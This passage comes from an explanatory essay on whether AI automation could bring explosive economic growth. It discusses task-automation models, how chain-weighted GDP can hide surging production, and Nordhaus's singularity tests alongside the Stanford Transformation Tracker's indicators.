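Some weak links aren't technical. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may adapt slowly.

### Is the past the right guide?

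The data in the paper end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the series. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to learn in ways that transfer between tasks, but that it hadn't yet spread enough to affect these figures. The paper's measured automation rate in software rose substantially over time, which fits this view, but measured automation in the private business sector as a whole has slowed slightly since 2000.

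Coey, whose essay responds to the January numbers, raises a related doubt about the model's parameters. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If each 1 per cent improvement in technology required 2 per cent more research instead of 3, and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode even if past patterns of automation continued.

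Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. If a few tasks still done by people are holding the economy back, inventors have a strong incentive to concentrate on those. Jones and Tonetti can reply that their method already assumes machines take over expensive tasks first. The incentive existed throughout the period they measured, so the historical automation rate should partly reflect it. But the incentive would grow stronger as fewer tasks remained and each took a larger share of costs.

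The model's single stock of ideas also leaves no way for AI research to improve itself directly. Better technology speeds up research only by raising output, which then pays for more research. Coey suggests separating AI ideas from other ideas, as Davidson and colleagues and Tadepalli do in different ways. An acceleration could then begin inside AI research before it had much effect on GDP. Jones thinks research has weak links too, since computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth would accelerate only once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. We can't learn from the historical data how many of those decisions AI can already make.

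Coey also suggests adding digital workers that can do the same tasks as people and whose number grows with investment in AI. Digital workers are a kind of capital, so if they can do every human task, the result is the full automation that the model already includes. But they could change the speed, because firms can add computing capacity much faster than the population grows.

His last suggestion applies even if AI replaces nobody. The model treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, so a better computer doesn't make a worker more skilled at the tasks that remain. In practice, many people use AI as an aid. In the growth accounting, an extra point of productivity growth in human tasks adds 0.65 points to TFP growth, because labour receives 65 per cent of income, while an extra point for machines adds only 0.35. An AI system that helped nurses or electricians work faster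 would therefore raise productivity in the tasks that limit growth. Jones and Tonetti could treat this as partial automation by splitting a nurse's work into the parts that AI does and the parts that only the nurse can do. Their instructions to ChatGPT allow for partly automated tasks, but it is unclear how well they capture a tool that makes someone better at the whole job.

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to combine elements of both. The computer industry is a demanding benchmark, since few industries have ever improved as quickly. But its automation rate of about 4 per cent a year comes from decades in which engineers had to design a machine or program for each new task. A general-purpose system that could learn many tasks at once might automate them much faster.

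## Could production accelerate greatly while measured GDP does not?

Jones and Tonetti describe a takeoff as faster growth in income per person, and most forecasts of explosive growth similarly use real GDP. But real GDP growth is a weighted average of growth across very different products, and the weights change with prices. Under some conditions, machines could make vastly more of almost everything while real GDP grew no faster than it does today.

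### Why statisticians keep updating the prices

Until 1996, US statisticians valued each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows that this worked badly once computers became cheap, because older prices gave each new computer more weight. Real growth in 1998 was 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices.

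Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, gives an extreme example of this. If a transistor cost $1,000 in 1949, the nearly 10²¹ transistors that factories now make each year would be worth about $10²⁴ at that price, roughly ten billion times the output of the world economy. But nobody would buy that many transistors at $1,000 each.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis now uses chain-weighting. It calculates growth between consecutive years twice, once with the earlier year's prices and once with the later year's, and takes the geometric mean. It then multiplies the yearly results to measure growth over longer periods. Growth in 1998 therefore depends only on prices and quantities in 1997 and 1998.

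An example from John Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, is easy to extend. An economy produces three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1. Then brass becomes ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much, while nothing changes for apples. Suppose the same thing happens to brass every year for five years:

| Year | Brass's share of spending | GDP growth at year-0 prices | Chain-weighted GDP growth |
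|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 33% | 200% | 102% |
| 2 | 20% | 333% | 67% |
| 3 | 11% | 385% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 397% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 399% | 13% |

Brass output grows at the same rate throughout, but it adds less to chain-weighted growth as its share of spending falls. Over the five years, total output rises about 1,560-fold at the original prices, 6.6-fold with chain-weighting and 3 per cent at the final prices.

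With chain-weighting, the real output of different sectors no longer adds up to real GDP. Whelan warns that subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the US economy seem to have grown by 2.1 per cent a year in 1996–98, compared with 3.8 per cent for the whole. That greatly exaggerates the role of computers. Shares of spending at current prices avoid this problem because they add up to the whole.

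### A fully automated economy that grows by 1.5 per cent

Trammell imagines an economy with a constant population, an old good and, later, a new one. Everyone's utility, the economist's term for how well off people are by their own preferences, is

U = log x₁ + x₂,

where x₁ is the quantity of the old good and x₂ the quantity of the new one. An extra unit of the old good adds 1/x₁ to utility, so it matters less the more people have. An extra unit of the new good always adds 1.

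At first only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2 per cent a year. When each person has one unit, an invention fully automates production of the old good and makes the new good possible. Both goods cost the same to make, and productivity in both grows by 30 per cent a year. People keep consuming one unit of the old good, because they would rather have a unit of the new good than a second unit of the old one. All the extra capacity goes into the new good, and GDP grows by 30 per cent a year.

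After 14 years the economy can make 67 units in total, and people choose 1 of the old good and 66 of the new. The old good then has 1/67 of spending. From this point, productivity in the old good grows by 100 per cent a year and productivity in the new good stops growing. Each time the old good's output doubles, an extra unit becomes half as valuable, but people could get twice as many units by giving up one of the new good. They therefore have no reason to change how they divide their spending, and GDP grows at

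1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% = 1.5% a year.

| Period | GDP growth with the new good | GDP growth if nobody had invented it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 1.5% | 100% |

(All rates are continuous.)

In year 14 both economies have the same real GDP, but utility is 66 with the new good and 4.2 without it. The economy without the new good would need another 62 years of growth at 100 per cent to reach a utility of 66. By then its real GDP would be about 10²⁷ times as large as in year 14.

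In Trammell's example, GDP growth slows even though machines can make everything, because the invention that speeds up production also introduces a new product whose productivity later stops growing. Baumol's argument is about existing products, and people usually apply it to AI by pointing to work that only humans can do. A natural objection is that few products requiring such work matter much, but this objection doesn't apply to Trammell's example.

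The example also doesn't depend on statisticians missing the benefits of a new product. When the new good appears, its price is just high enough that nobody buys it yet, so there is no initial benefit to miss.

This result depends on leaving out investment. It assumes that people consume everything they produce, so nobody builds more machines. If the stock of machines grew by 15 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of full automation, output of the new good would grow about as fast even if the machines themselves didn't improve, and GDP growth would be at least 15 per cent. Investment also counts in GDP directly. If machines took a fifth of spending and production of machines doubled every year, that alone would add 20 percentage points to GDP growth. GDP can grow slowly while machines build more machines only if something other than a shortage of machines limits output of the products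 people spend most on.

### Every product's output can explode

A continual supply of new products could let production accelerate greatly while measured GDP does not. Trammell's note "Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP" gives an example in which the output of every good grows hyperbolically, approaching infinity as a finite date nears, while GDP grows at a constant rate. His 2026 essay works through a similar model.

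In the essay, people can choose from an endless series of goods. Consuming x units of any one of them gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which can never exceed 1. Each good has a date at which it becomes free, and its productivity before then is inversely proportional to the time remaining. Trammell finds that GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time. If the unit is a century, that is 4 per cent a year, and goods at different stages look like this:

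| Years until the good is free | Units each person consumes | Growth in quantity per year | Share of spending, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.9% | 94% |
| 37 | 1.0 | 2.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.3% | 63% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 145% | 2% |

Growth multiplied by spending share is the same in every row. As a good's output grows explosively, its share of spending shrinks just enough to keep its contribution to GDP growth constant, and once the good is free it contributes nothing. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead.

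The early rise in each good's share has some historical support. Trammell cites James Bessen's work on important categories of goods whose shares grew as the goods became more abundant, then fell once people had nearly enough. He tentatively suggests that this pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) also tries to explain steady GDP growth without assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially. In his model, the same number of new goods appears in each period.

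In Trammell's model, a general acceleration would still raise GDP growth. If every good became free ten times as quickly, GDP would grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. So a takeoff could fail to show up in GDP only if it changed which products people buy as well as how fast technology advances.

### Are new goods necessary?

Riedel objects that the slowdown in the two-good example comes almost entirely from the shape of the utility function. He keeps the function but makes both goods available from the start, with constant productivity growth of r₁ in the first and a much lower r₂ in the second. People buy only the first good until they have one unit. They then start buying the second, and t years later GDP grows at

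r₂ + (r₁ − r₂)·e^(−r₂t).

If r₁ is 20 per cent, r₂ is 1 per cent and nobody invents or automates anything, growth falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent after one century and 3.6 per cent after two centuries.

Riedel concludes that the past is a reasonable guide to growth after automation. A change in what people want could slow GDP growth at any time, but he sees little reason to expect such a change just as AI arrives.

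Trammell agrees that the mechanism is "basically Baumol" if the second good was always possible. But he thinks the timing would be no coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production could also make the new products possible. The change could also come later. At 30 per cent growth, the economy would be hundreds of times larger within 25 years, and people that rich might want quite different things.

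Riedel then asked what product people could never make without full automation, however long they waited, and could think only of contrived examples. Trammell added "new goods" to the title of his post and said he was arguing only that the effect was possible.

Riedel is right about the mathematics, and his version shows that new goods aren't necessary. But it doesn't follow that we can use past spending to predict how people will spend when they are hundreds of times richer. The answer depends on whether some people will keep wanting things that machines can supply in ever larger quantities. Riedel expects rapid GDP growth as long as enough people have ambitions without an upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

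In the same discussion, Karthik Tadepalli suggests that new products have historically needed a lot of labour, which kept them expensive. If the products that AI makes possible need mostly capital, he expects productivity in making them to keep growing. Trammell replies that output of every good can grow explosively while GDP grows slowly, as in his model with an endless series of goods.

New goods might also improve faster than old ones, as semiconductors did, and raise GDP growth. Trammell gives two reasons to expect the opposite. A larger range of products leaves fewer researchers to work on each one, and producers who learn by doing may improve slowly while they make only small quantities. Neither reason shows that new products will improve slowly once machines do the research and production.

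### What a smooth GDP curve can hide

Wentworth uses his brass example to argue that steady GDP growth is almost no evidence about whether AI will advance smoothly. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, while the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. He argues that real GDP mostly measures the products that technology has changed least. Even after a huge jump in AI, he says, real GDP growth would look smooth, because the things that had not become cheaper would dominate the index.

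This is too strong in two respects. First, the argument assumes that statisticians value the whole period at recent prices. Chain-weighting instead values each year's growth at prices from around that year, so it counts the early part of a boom while the product is still expensive. In the brass example, chain-weighted GDP more than doubles in the first year, and then its growth fades. Wentworth acknowledges that rapid growth in one sector can raise chain-weighted GDP growth for a few years.

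The other problem is that brass's share of spending falls only because demand for it is limited. The figures imply a σ of about 0.7. If people had bought ten times as much brass instead of five, σ would be 1, brass would have kept half of all spending and GDP would have more than tripled every year. Smooth growth in the past is therefore evidence that no product with a large share of spending had a sudden acceleration in production, but it is weak evidence about technologies with small shares, and AI had a very small share until recently.

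A new product may also be so cheap when it first appears that it never takes a large share of spending. One commenter on the essay imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, it raises GDP a lot. If it costs almost nothing from the start, it adds little, and GDP may even fall as people stop buying other medical care.

Wentworth prefers to value output at old prices when asking how strange the future would look to someone today. By that measure, an ordinary desk full of electronics would have cost a fortune in 1960. Trammell objects that if someone invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices could grow enormously without the world looking very different.

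Another commenter makes a similar point about wine bottled in 2058, which nobody can buy at any price before that year but which will then cost a few dollars. That fall in price won't be a revolution, because other wine is nearly as good. A price can fall enormously without mattering much to anyone, so GDP should give such products little weight. Wentworth replied that he was discussing forecasts of technology, not human welfare. But for forecasting technology, measuring it directly is simpler than multiplying it by a price from 1960.

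### Slow growth in a transformed economy

Coey argues in a 2025 essay on cost disease that slow aggregate growth is compatible with a transformed economy. In his example, people want houses and computer code, only code gets cheaper, and growth falls towards zero as in Baumol's model. The result is still very different from zero growth in today's economy, because everyone has as much code as they could use.

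How much better off people are in that economy depends on σ. If they always spend the same proportions of income on each product, however rich they are, chain-weighted GDP captures the gain from falling prices exactly. With half of spending on code at the start, even free code could raise real consumption by no more than these multiples:

| σ | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
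| 0.8 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | about 1,000-fold |

Living standards could rise greatly if σ is close to 1, but GDP would grow by the same multiple during the transition. Coey is right that low growth after such a transition doesn't mean people are poor. But low growth throughout the transition would rule out a large gain in living standards, unless people's spending patterns changed with income, new products mattered in the way Trammell describes, or statisticians missed much of the improvement. Coey acknowledges in a footnote that GDP tracks welfare only under restrictive assumptions about preferences.

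Those assumptions are false, since spending patterns change with income. Trammell shows that real GDP can then depend on the order of events as well as on what people consume. Suppose food output grows by 5 per cent a year, and someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 per cent a year. GDP growth falls, though people have as much food as they would have had without the quartets. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same food as in a world that never had them, but real GDP is lower.

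GDP is still useful for comparing countries in the same year, or the same country over time. A country with a higher GDP can usually buy more of everything available. Trammell's doubts are about comparing different possible futures, in which people invent different things.

### What depends on GDP, and what doesn't

Tax revenue depends on spending and income at current prices. If incomes barely grow in money terms, nearly free software alone doesn't make a government's debts easier to repay. What its revenue can buy depends on relative prices. The revenue might buy less human nursing than before but almost unlimited computing.

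Military power depends more on physical quantities. Suppose a country spends 1 per cent of GDP on drones each year, their price halves every year relative to everything else, and real GDP grows by 1.5 per cent a year. After ten years the country can buy nearly 1,200 times as many drones each year, although real GDP is only 16 per cent higher. Drones contribute about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. They might still be of limited use if the country lacked targets, secure communications or people to direct them, so weak links can limit military power too.

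Research is similar, because laboratories can make important discoveries while accounting for a small share of spending. A discovery that helps someone build a dangerous weapon may not raise GDP at all. Energy use is physical too, but a large increase would be more likely to show up in GDP. If energy kept 5 per cent of spending and its use doubled every year, it would add several percentage points to annual growth. Its share would have to shrink quickly to prevent that.

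Trammell notes that people have used forecasts of GDP growth as a proxy for AI's effects on geopolitics and for its existential risks. He now thinks GDP growth is less closely linked to either than he once did. For example, a safety law triggered only when GDP growth passed 10 per cent might take effect too late or never.

Welfare is the hardest consequence to assign to either group. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to infer it from how much money people demand for accepting a small risk of death, which economists convert into the "value of a statistical life" (VSL). People with better lives have more to lose, but they also demand more simply because an extra dollar means less to them. Interest rates give an estimate of how fast the value of an extra dollar is falling, so

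growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate.

The baseline estimates imply that Americans' lifetime utility has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940. If utility is a fixed function of consumption with an upper limit, growth in consumption would have raised it only about twofold. Trammell and Jones think new and better products may explain the difference by raising the limit. But the work is preliminary, and adding two percentage points to the interest rate eliminates the fivefold gain. The work supports the idea that GDP can miss large changes in welfare, but it doesn't establish how large those changes have been.

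### What Trammell expects

In 2025 Trammell thought sufficiently advanced AI was much more likely than not to push world growth above 10 per cent a year, roughly the fastest rate that East Asian economies sustained while catching up. He doesn't predict growth of 1.5 per cent after full automation, and he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of automation.

By August 2026 he had estimated how fast growth might peak if machines can do everything. His central case is a rate roughly one million to ten million times today's, based on how quickly machines might reproduce. (For comparison, some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.) But he gives a one in four chance that growth would peak at no more than ten times today's rate.

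Trammell also thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts and human contact. Some of these limits would result only from how GDP is measured. Banning people from renting out beaches, for instance, would make measured growth explode again but leave everyone worse off.

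Combining these possibilities gives a median peak growth rate of about ten times today's. For the world economy, that is close to the 30 per cent a year that forecasters often call explosive.

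## Which shares would show that a takeoff had begun?

If a takeoff can show up late or only faintly in real GDP, it might show up sooner in shares of spending, income and capital. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) turns this idea into a set of tests. Nordhaus uses "Singularity" for a point after which growth accelerates sharply, and dates it to the year when growth passes 20 per cent.

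The paper has two later versions with the same title. Nordhaus (2017) is a revised draft with a different list of tests, and Nordhaus (2021) is the published version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The tests and figures below come from the 2015 version unless otherwise dated.

### Two routes to faster growth

On the demand side, information goods such as phones and computers get cheaper, and buyers move their spending towards them. Spending shifts this way only if σ between information goods and other products is above 1. In Nordhaus's example, the price of computers falls by 10 per cent a year relative to other consumer goods and σ is 1.25, so relative spending on computers rises by 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, their share of consumer spending would have risen from 2.0 per cent in 2000 to 2.6 per cent a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened.

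At that pace, computers would take about 155 years to reach half of spending. Growth in consumption could never exceed 10 per cent a year, the rate at which computers improve. Nordhaus called this process a "demand-side Singularity" in 2015, but by 2017 he had concluded that demand alone can't produce a Singularity.

On the supply side, firms replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. If A is the productivity of this capital, K its quantity, L labour and α capital's share of income, then

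growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L.

The outcome depends on σ between information capital and labour:

| σ | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |
| Exactly 1 | constant | constant, at α/(1 − α) times the growth of A |
| Above 1 | rises towards 100% | keeps rising |

In the last case output becomes proportional to capital and growth accelerates, as under full automation with improving machines, although people still work.

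Nordhaus simulated this case with a constant workforce, capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and a σ of 1.25. Capital's share and the growth rate rise together. Growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80 per cent, and after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart.

In this simulation, labour's share falls towards zero, yet wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80. Under these assumptions, wages grow four fifths (1/σ) as fast as output. The result depends on treating all workers as alike. Nordhaus notes that if unskilled workers were perfect substitutes for computers, their wages would fall as fast as the price of computers. He compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once but whose skill lost its value when calculating machines arrived.

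### Seven tests on American data

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side:

| Quantity | Prediction before a Singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending share of the consumer products whose prices fall fastest | rises | fell slightly, 1929–2012 | negative |
| TFP growth | rises | averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | negative |
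| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | positive |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | falls ever faster | fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | negative |
| Real capital relative to output | rises very fast | fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same three periods | negative |
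| Information capital's share of all capital | rises towards 100% | rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | positive |
| Real wage growth | rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–13 | negative |

The demand test uses up to 89 categories of consumer spending. If differences in income elasticity don't affect the results, Nordhaus's estimates imply a σ of about 0.56 over the whole period and 0.81 when he pools shorter periods. The estimate for 1990–2013 alone is 1.17, but it is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

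Six information-related categories, including internet services and video equipment, differed from the rest. Their prices fell and their combined share of spending rose in every period Nordhaus examined. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, a newspaper column about the tests, wrongly reports that spending on such products is shrinking as a proportion of the total. Nordhaus's negative verdict is about the link between prices and shares across all consumer products, though he also found no consistent sign of elastic demand within the six categories.

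### Is the crossing point a century away?

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extrapolated the trends to the 80 per cent level used in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share of the capital stock would take more than a century. He concluded that the Singularity "is not near".

The second date depends on how one extends the trend. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 to 10.1 per cent of private fixed assets between 1960 and 2012. Their share would reach 80 per cent in about 140 years if it kept growing at the same proportional rate, but would take more than 600 years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points a year.

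The share in the simulation is the part of all income that information capital earns, and neither series measures it. The model groups buildings and ordinary machines with labour, whereas the data on capital's share of income count them as capital. Information technology earned only about 3 per cent of business income in Jones and Tonetti's data. By a rough calculation, that share would take more than 150 years to reach 80 per cent at the simulation's growth rates.

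All these dates depend on technology continuing to improve as it did in the past. They show that slow substitution towards computers would not bring a takeoff this century, but they are little help in predicting the effects of a technology that could suddenly do many more tasks.

### What changed in the later versions

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus dropped the tests of wages and capital prices and no longer counted the demand test among the tests for a Singularity. He added a direct test of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour, which he considered crucial, but he judged the result ambiguous. For 1948–2014, he estimated σ at 1.08 assuming that technical progress favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 assuming that it steadily favoured one of them.

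He also estimated σ between particular kinds of information capital and other capital. For information-processing equipment, σ was 1.21 over 1965–2015 but 0.71 after 2000. For software, it was 1.25 after 2000. The estimates after 2000 fit the earlier evidence that computers' share of income has declined while investment has shifted towards software.

The other new test is meant to detect an acceleration that poor statistics might be hiding. If statisticians missed large improvements in the computers and software that airlines buy, airlines would seem to produce far more from the same inputs, so their measured TFP would surge. Nordhaus looked for such surges outside information technology between 1987 and 2014 and found no general pattern. The only industry that stood out was computers and electronics, where measured TFP grew 8 per cent a year.

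Nordhaus's estimates of unmeasured consumer gains are less reliable, because two of his calculations appear to be wrong. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5 per cent of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, which he considers an upper bound, they would underestimate aggregate growth by 0.25 points, not the 0.025 he gives. In the 2015 version, his assumptions about the value of time spent online imply a benefit of roughly $400 billion a year, not $135 billion, which would add about 0.1 points to annual growth instead of 0.04. Together, these corrections could turn flat productivity growth into a mild acceleration, but nothing close to a Singularity.

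The two positive tests avoid most of this problem because they use shares at current prices. In the final count for 2017, they were still positive, though weakly, and the other four were negative or ambiguous. The article's introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, calls the conclusion tentative but says the tests can give "early warning signs".

### Would the tests give early warning?

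The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks another great acceleration of growth is possible, responded to the working paper in *Failed Singularity Model*. He counted four of the six supply-side predictions as having the wrong sign, and added that the best estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1. He still praised the paper for setting a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better.

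In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of task automation, σ is 0.3, and growth can stay near its historical rate for decades before it explodes. Most of Nordhaus's tests would be negative for much of that time. Their negative results are therefore good evidence against his mechanism, in which capital as a whole gradually replaces labour because σ exceeds 1, but weaker evidence against a takeoff through automation of new tasks.

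A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* rejects the whole approach, arguing that if AI starts to improve itself once it crosses a threshold, the effect is "almost by definition invisible" in earlier economic data. The objection applies to productivity and wages, which respond only after firms have put the technology to use, but not to computing's share of investment. AI developers need chips, power stations and data centres before they reach any such threshold, so investors who expected a takeoff would pay for these in advance and that share would rise.

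One commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the tests more weight. On such economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still sees a meaningful probability that it comes soon. They reason that acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist. After some 40 years of relatively steady growth, they would therefore delay a forecast based on the long-run history of world output by at least 20 to 40 years. They also caution that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology.

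### The Transformation Tracker

The current successor to these tests is the Transformation Tracker, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents and updates monthly. It looks for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. On 1 July 2026 its 12 indicators stood as follows:

| Indicator | Evidence for transformation | The lab's observation |
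|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | strong | continues its historical rise |
| Software and R&D as a share of private non-residential fixed assets | strong | continues its historical rise |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of non-residential equipment | mild | back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | mild | rising since the pandemic |
| Ten-year real interest rate | mild | high, but within the historical range |
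| Growth of electricity generation | mild | slightly above average |
| Growth of output | neutral | near its average |
| TFP growth | neutral | no break |
| Labour productivity growth | neutral | no break |
| Growth of primary energy use | neutral | near its average |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | neutral | flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any sector | neutral | flat, below an earlier peak |

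The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It assigns the verdicts by a fixed procedure:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to each indicator up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how the indicator normally fluctuates around it. Shares enter as log odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
2. It takes the level of the trend line in 2010 and supposes that the indicator stayed there.
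3. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 around that flat level, allowing for normal fluctuations and for uncertainty about the trend.
4. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th is mild evidence. Values at or below the 20th percentile are contradictory evidence, and all others are neutral.

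The choice of 2010 as the benchmark matters a great deal. If capital's share rose by 0.2 points a year, as it did on average in Nordhaus's data after 1990, it would be 3.2 points above the benchmark by 2026 without any acceleration. The lab deliberately counts such a rise because it regards a persistent upward trend as evidence too. That is reasonable if a takeoff would involve a long, gradual rise in these shares, as in Nordhaus's simulation. But a "strong" verdict therefore doesn't require a recent break in the trend, and neither of the two strong indicators shows one.

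If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would normally reach at least "mild" by chance, and six or more would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. But the indicators overlap, because three of the six positive ones measure the mix of capital that firms own. The result is decent evidence that the economy has changed since 2010, but not that AI caused the change or that the change is speeding up.

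### Why the lab dropped three of the tests

The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also left out productivity growth that official accounts miss, because nobody publishes regular estimates. It plans to add a measure of this from its own research on the value of free and new goods.

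The lab drops the ratio of capital to output because, in theory, it could rise early in a takeoff and fall later. Firms might build a great deal of capital before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Once growth comes from machines that make more machines, each unit of capital produces more and more, and the ratio falls. Nordhaus's own equations support this reasoning. When σ is above 1, capital measured by the work it can do rises relative to output only up to a limit, while the number of machines of a given cost eventually falls relative to output.

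The same equations support the lab's use of interest rates. As machines improve without limit, a dollar invested in them earns more and more, so real interest rates should rise. Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that they would fall to zero, but that doesn't follow from his model. Rates might also rise in advance, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon. Interest rates are therefore one of the few indicators that could move before automation does, though heavy government borrowing can raise them too.

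### Capital's share along the supply chain

Capital's share in a single industry can be misleading, because an automated factory may buy parts from suppliers that employ many people. The lab therefore calculates a network-adjusted private capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labour throughout its supply chain.

Suppose that for each dollar of electronics sold, 40 cents pay for the maker's own capital, 20 cents go to its workers and 40 cents go to suppliers. If half of what suppliers receive ultimately goes to capital, capital's network-adjusted share is 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If machines replaced all the maker's workers and their 20 cents went to capital instead, the share would rise to 80 per cent. It could reach 100 per cent only if the suppliers, and everyone who supplied them, also stopped using labour.

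If the share reached 100 per cent, machines could reproduce themselves without human work. This might happen first in a few industries that make chips, robots and power equipment, while most of the economy still employed people. The lab therefore tracks the share in electronics separately, along with the highest share in any sector. Neither measure gives evidence that machines are starting to reproduce themselves in this way.

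The sector with the highest capital share of income hasn't necessarily automated anything. Housing and mining, for instance, can pay little to labour because much of their income goes to the owners of buildings and mineral deposits, which can't reproduce themselves. A rise in capital's share in electronics or machinery would be stronger evidence of a takeoff, because those sectors make equipment that can help produce more equipment.

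### False alarms and late signals

Capital's share of income can rise without any automation. For example, a company might pay $60 to workers and $40 to the owners of its capital. If it gains enough market power to raise its prices by 10 per cent without selling less, its revenue rises from $100 to $110 and wages stay at $60. Capital's measured share rises from 40 to about 45 per cent, although the company uses the same machines.

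Economists have many explanations for the actual rise in capital's share. Grossman and Oberfield, reviewing research on labour's falling share, list technology, globalisation, market power, weaker unions and changes in the workforce. They conclude that the studies collectively explain the decline "many times over", so we can't infer from the rise alone how much automation contributed. Nordhaus also warned that his series counts all income other than employees' pay, including some of the earnings of the self-employed, and that much of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors.

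Investment booms can distort the information-capital indicators, which measure what it would cost to replace firms' equipment and software, not what these assets earn. If companies bought a trillion dollars' worth of AI chips and found few customers, the share of information-processing equipment would jump anyway. That share has returned to its levels of the early 2000s, but this is an ambiguous sign because those levels followed the dot-com boom and didn't last. Software's share of software and R&D has another weakness, because it would rise if firms cut their research.

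Growth in electricity generation can reflect electric cars and heating as well as data centres. But energy use is a physical quantity, so it avoids the problems of measuring real GDP.

The most serious risk is that the signal comes too late. When tasks are complements, capital's share can stay flat for decades while machines take over most of the work, then rise abruptly as they take over the rest. In the earlier economy with σ at 0.5, machines do 86 per cent of tasks and capital receives 35 per cent of income. If machines then took over the remaining tasks at 42 per cent a year, the rate implied by Bayesian Investor's forecast, capital's share would reach about 85 per cent within two years. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, the same amount of automation would take more than 60 years, and new capital built in the meantime would hold the share down.

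This kind of takeoff would therefore show up earlier in the speed at which human tasks disappear than in capital's share of income, but measuring that speed still depends on rough estimates like those Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT.
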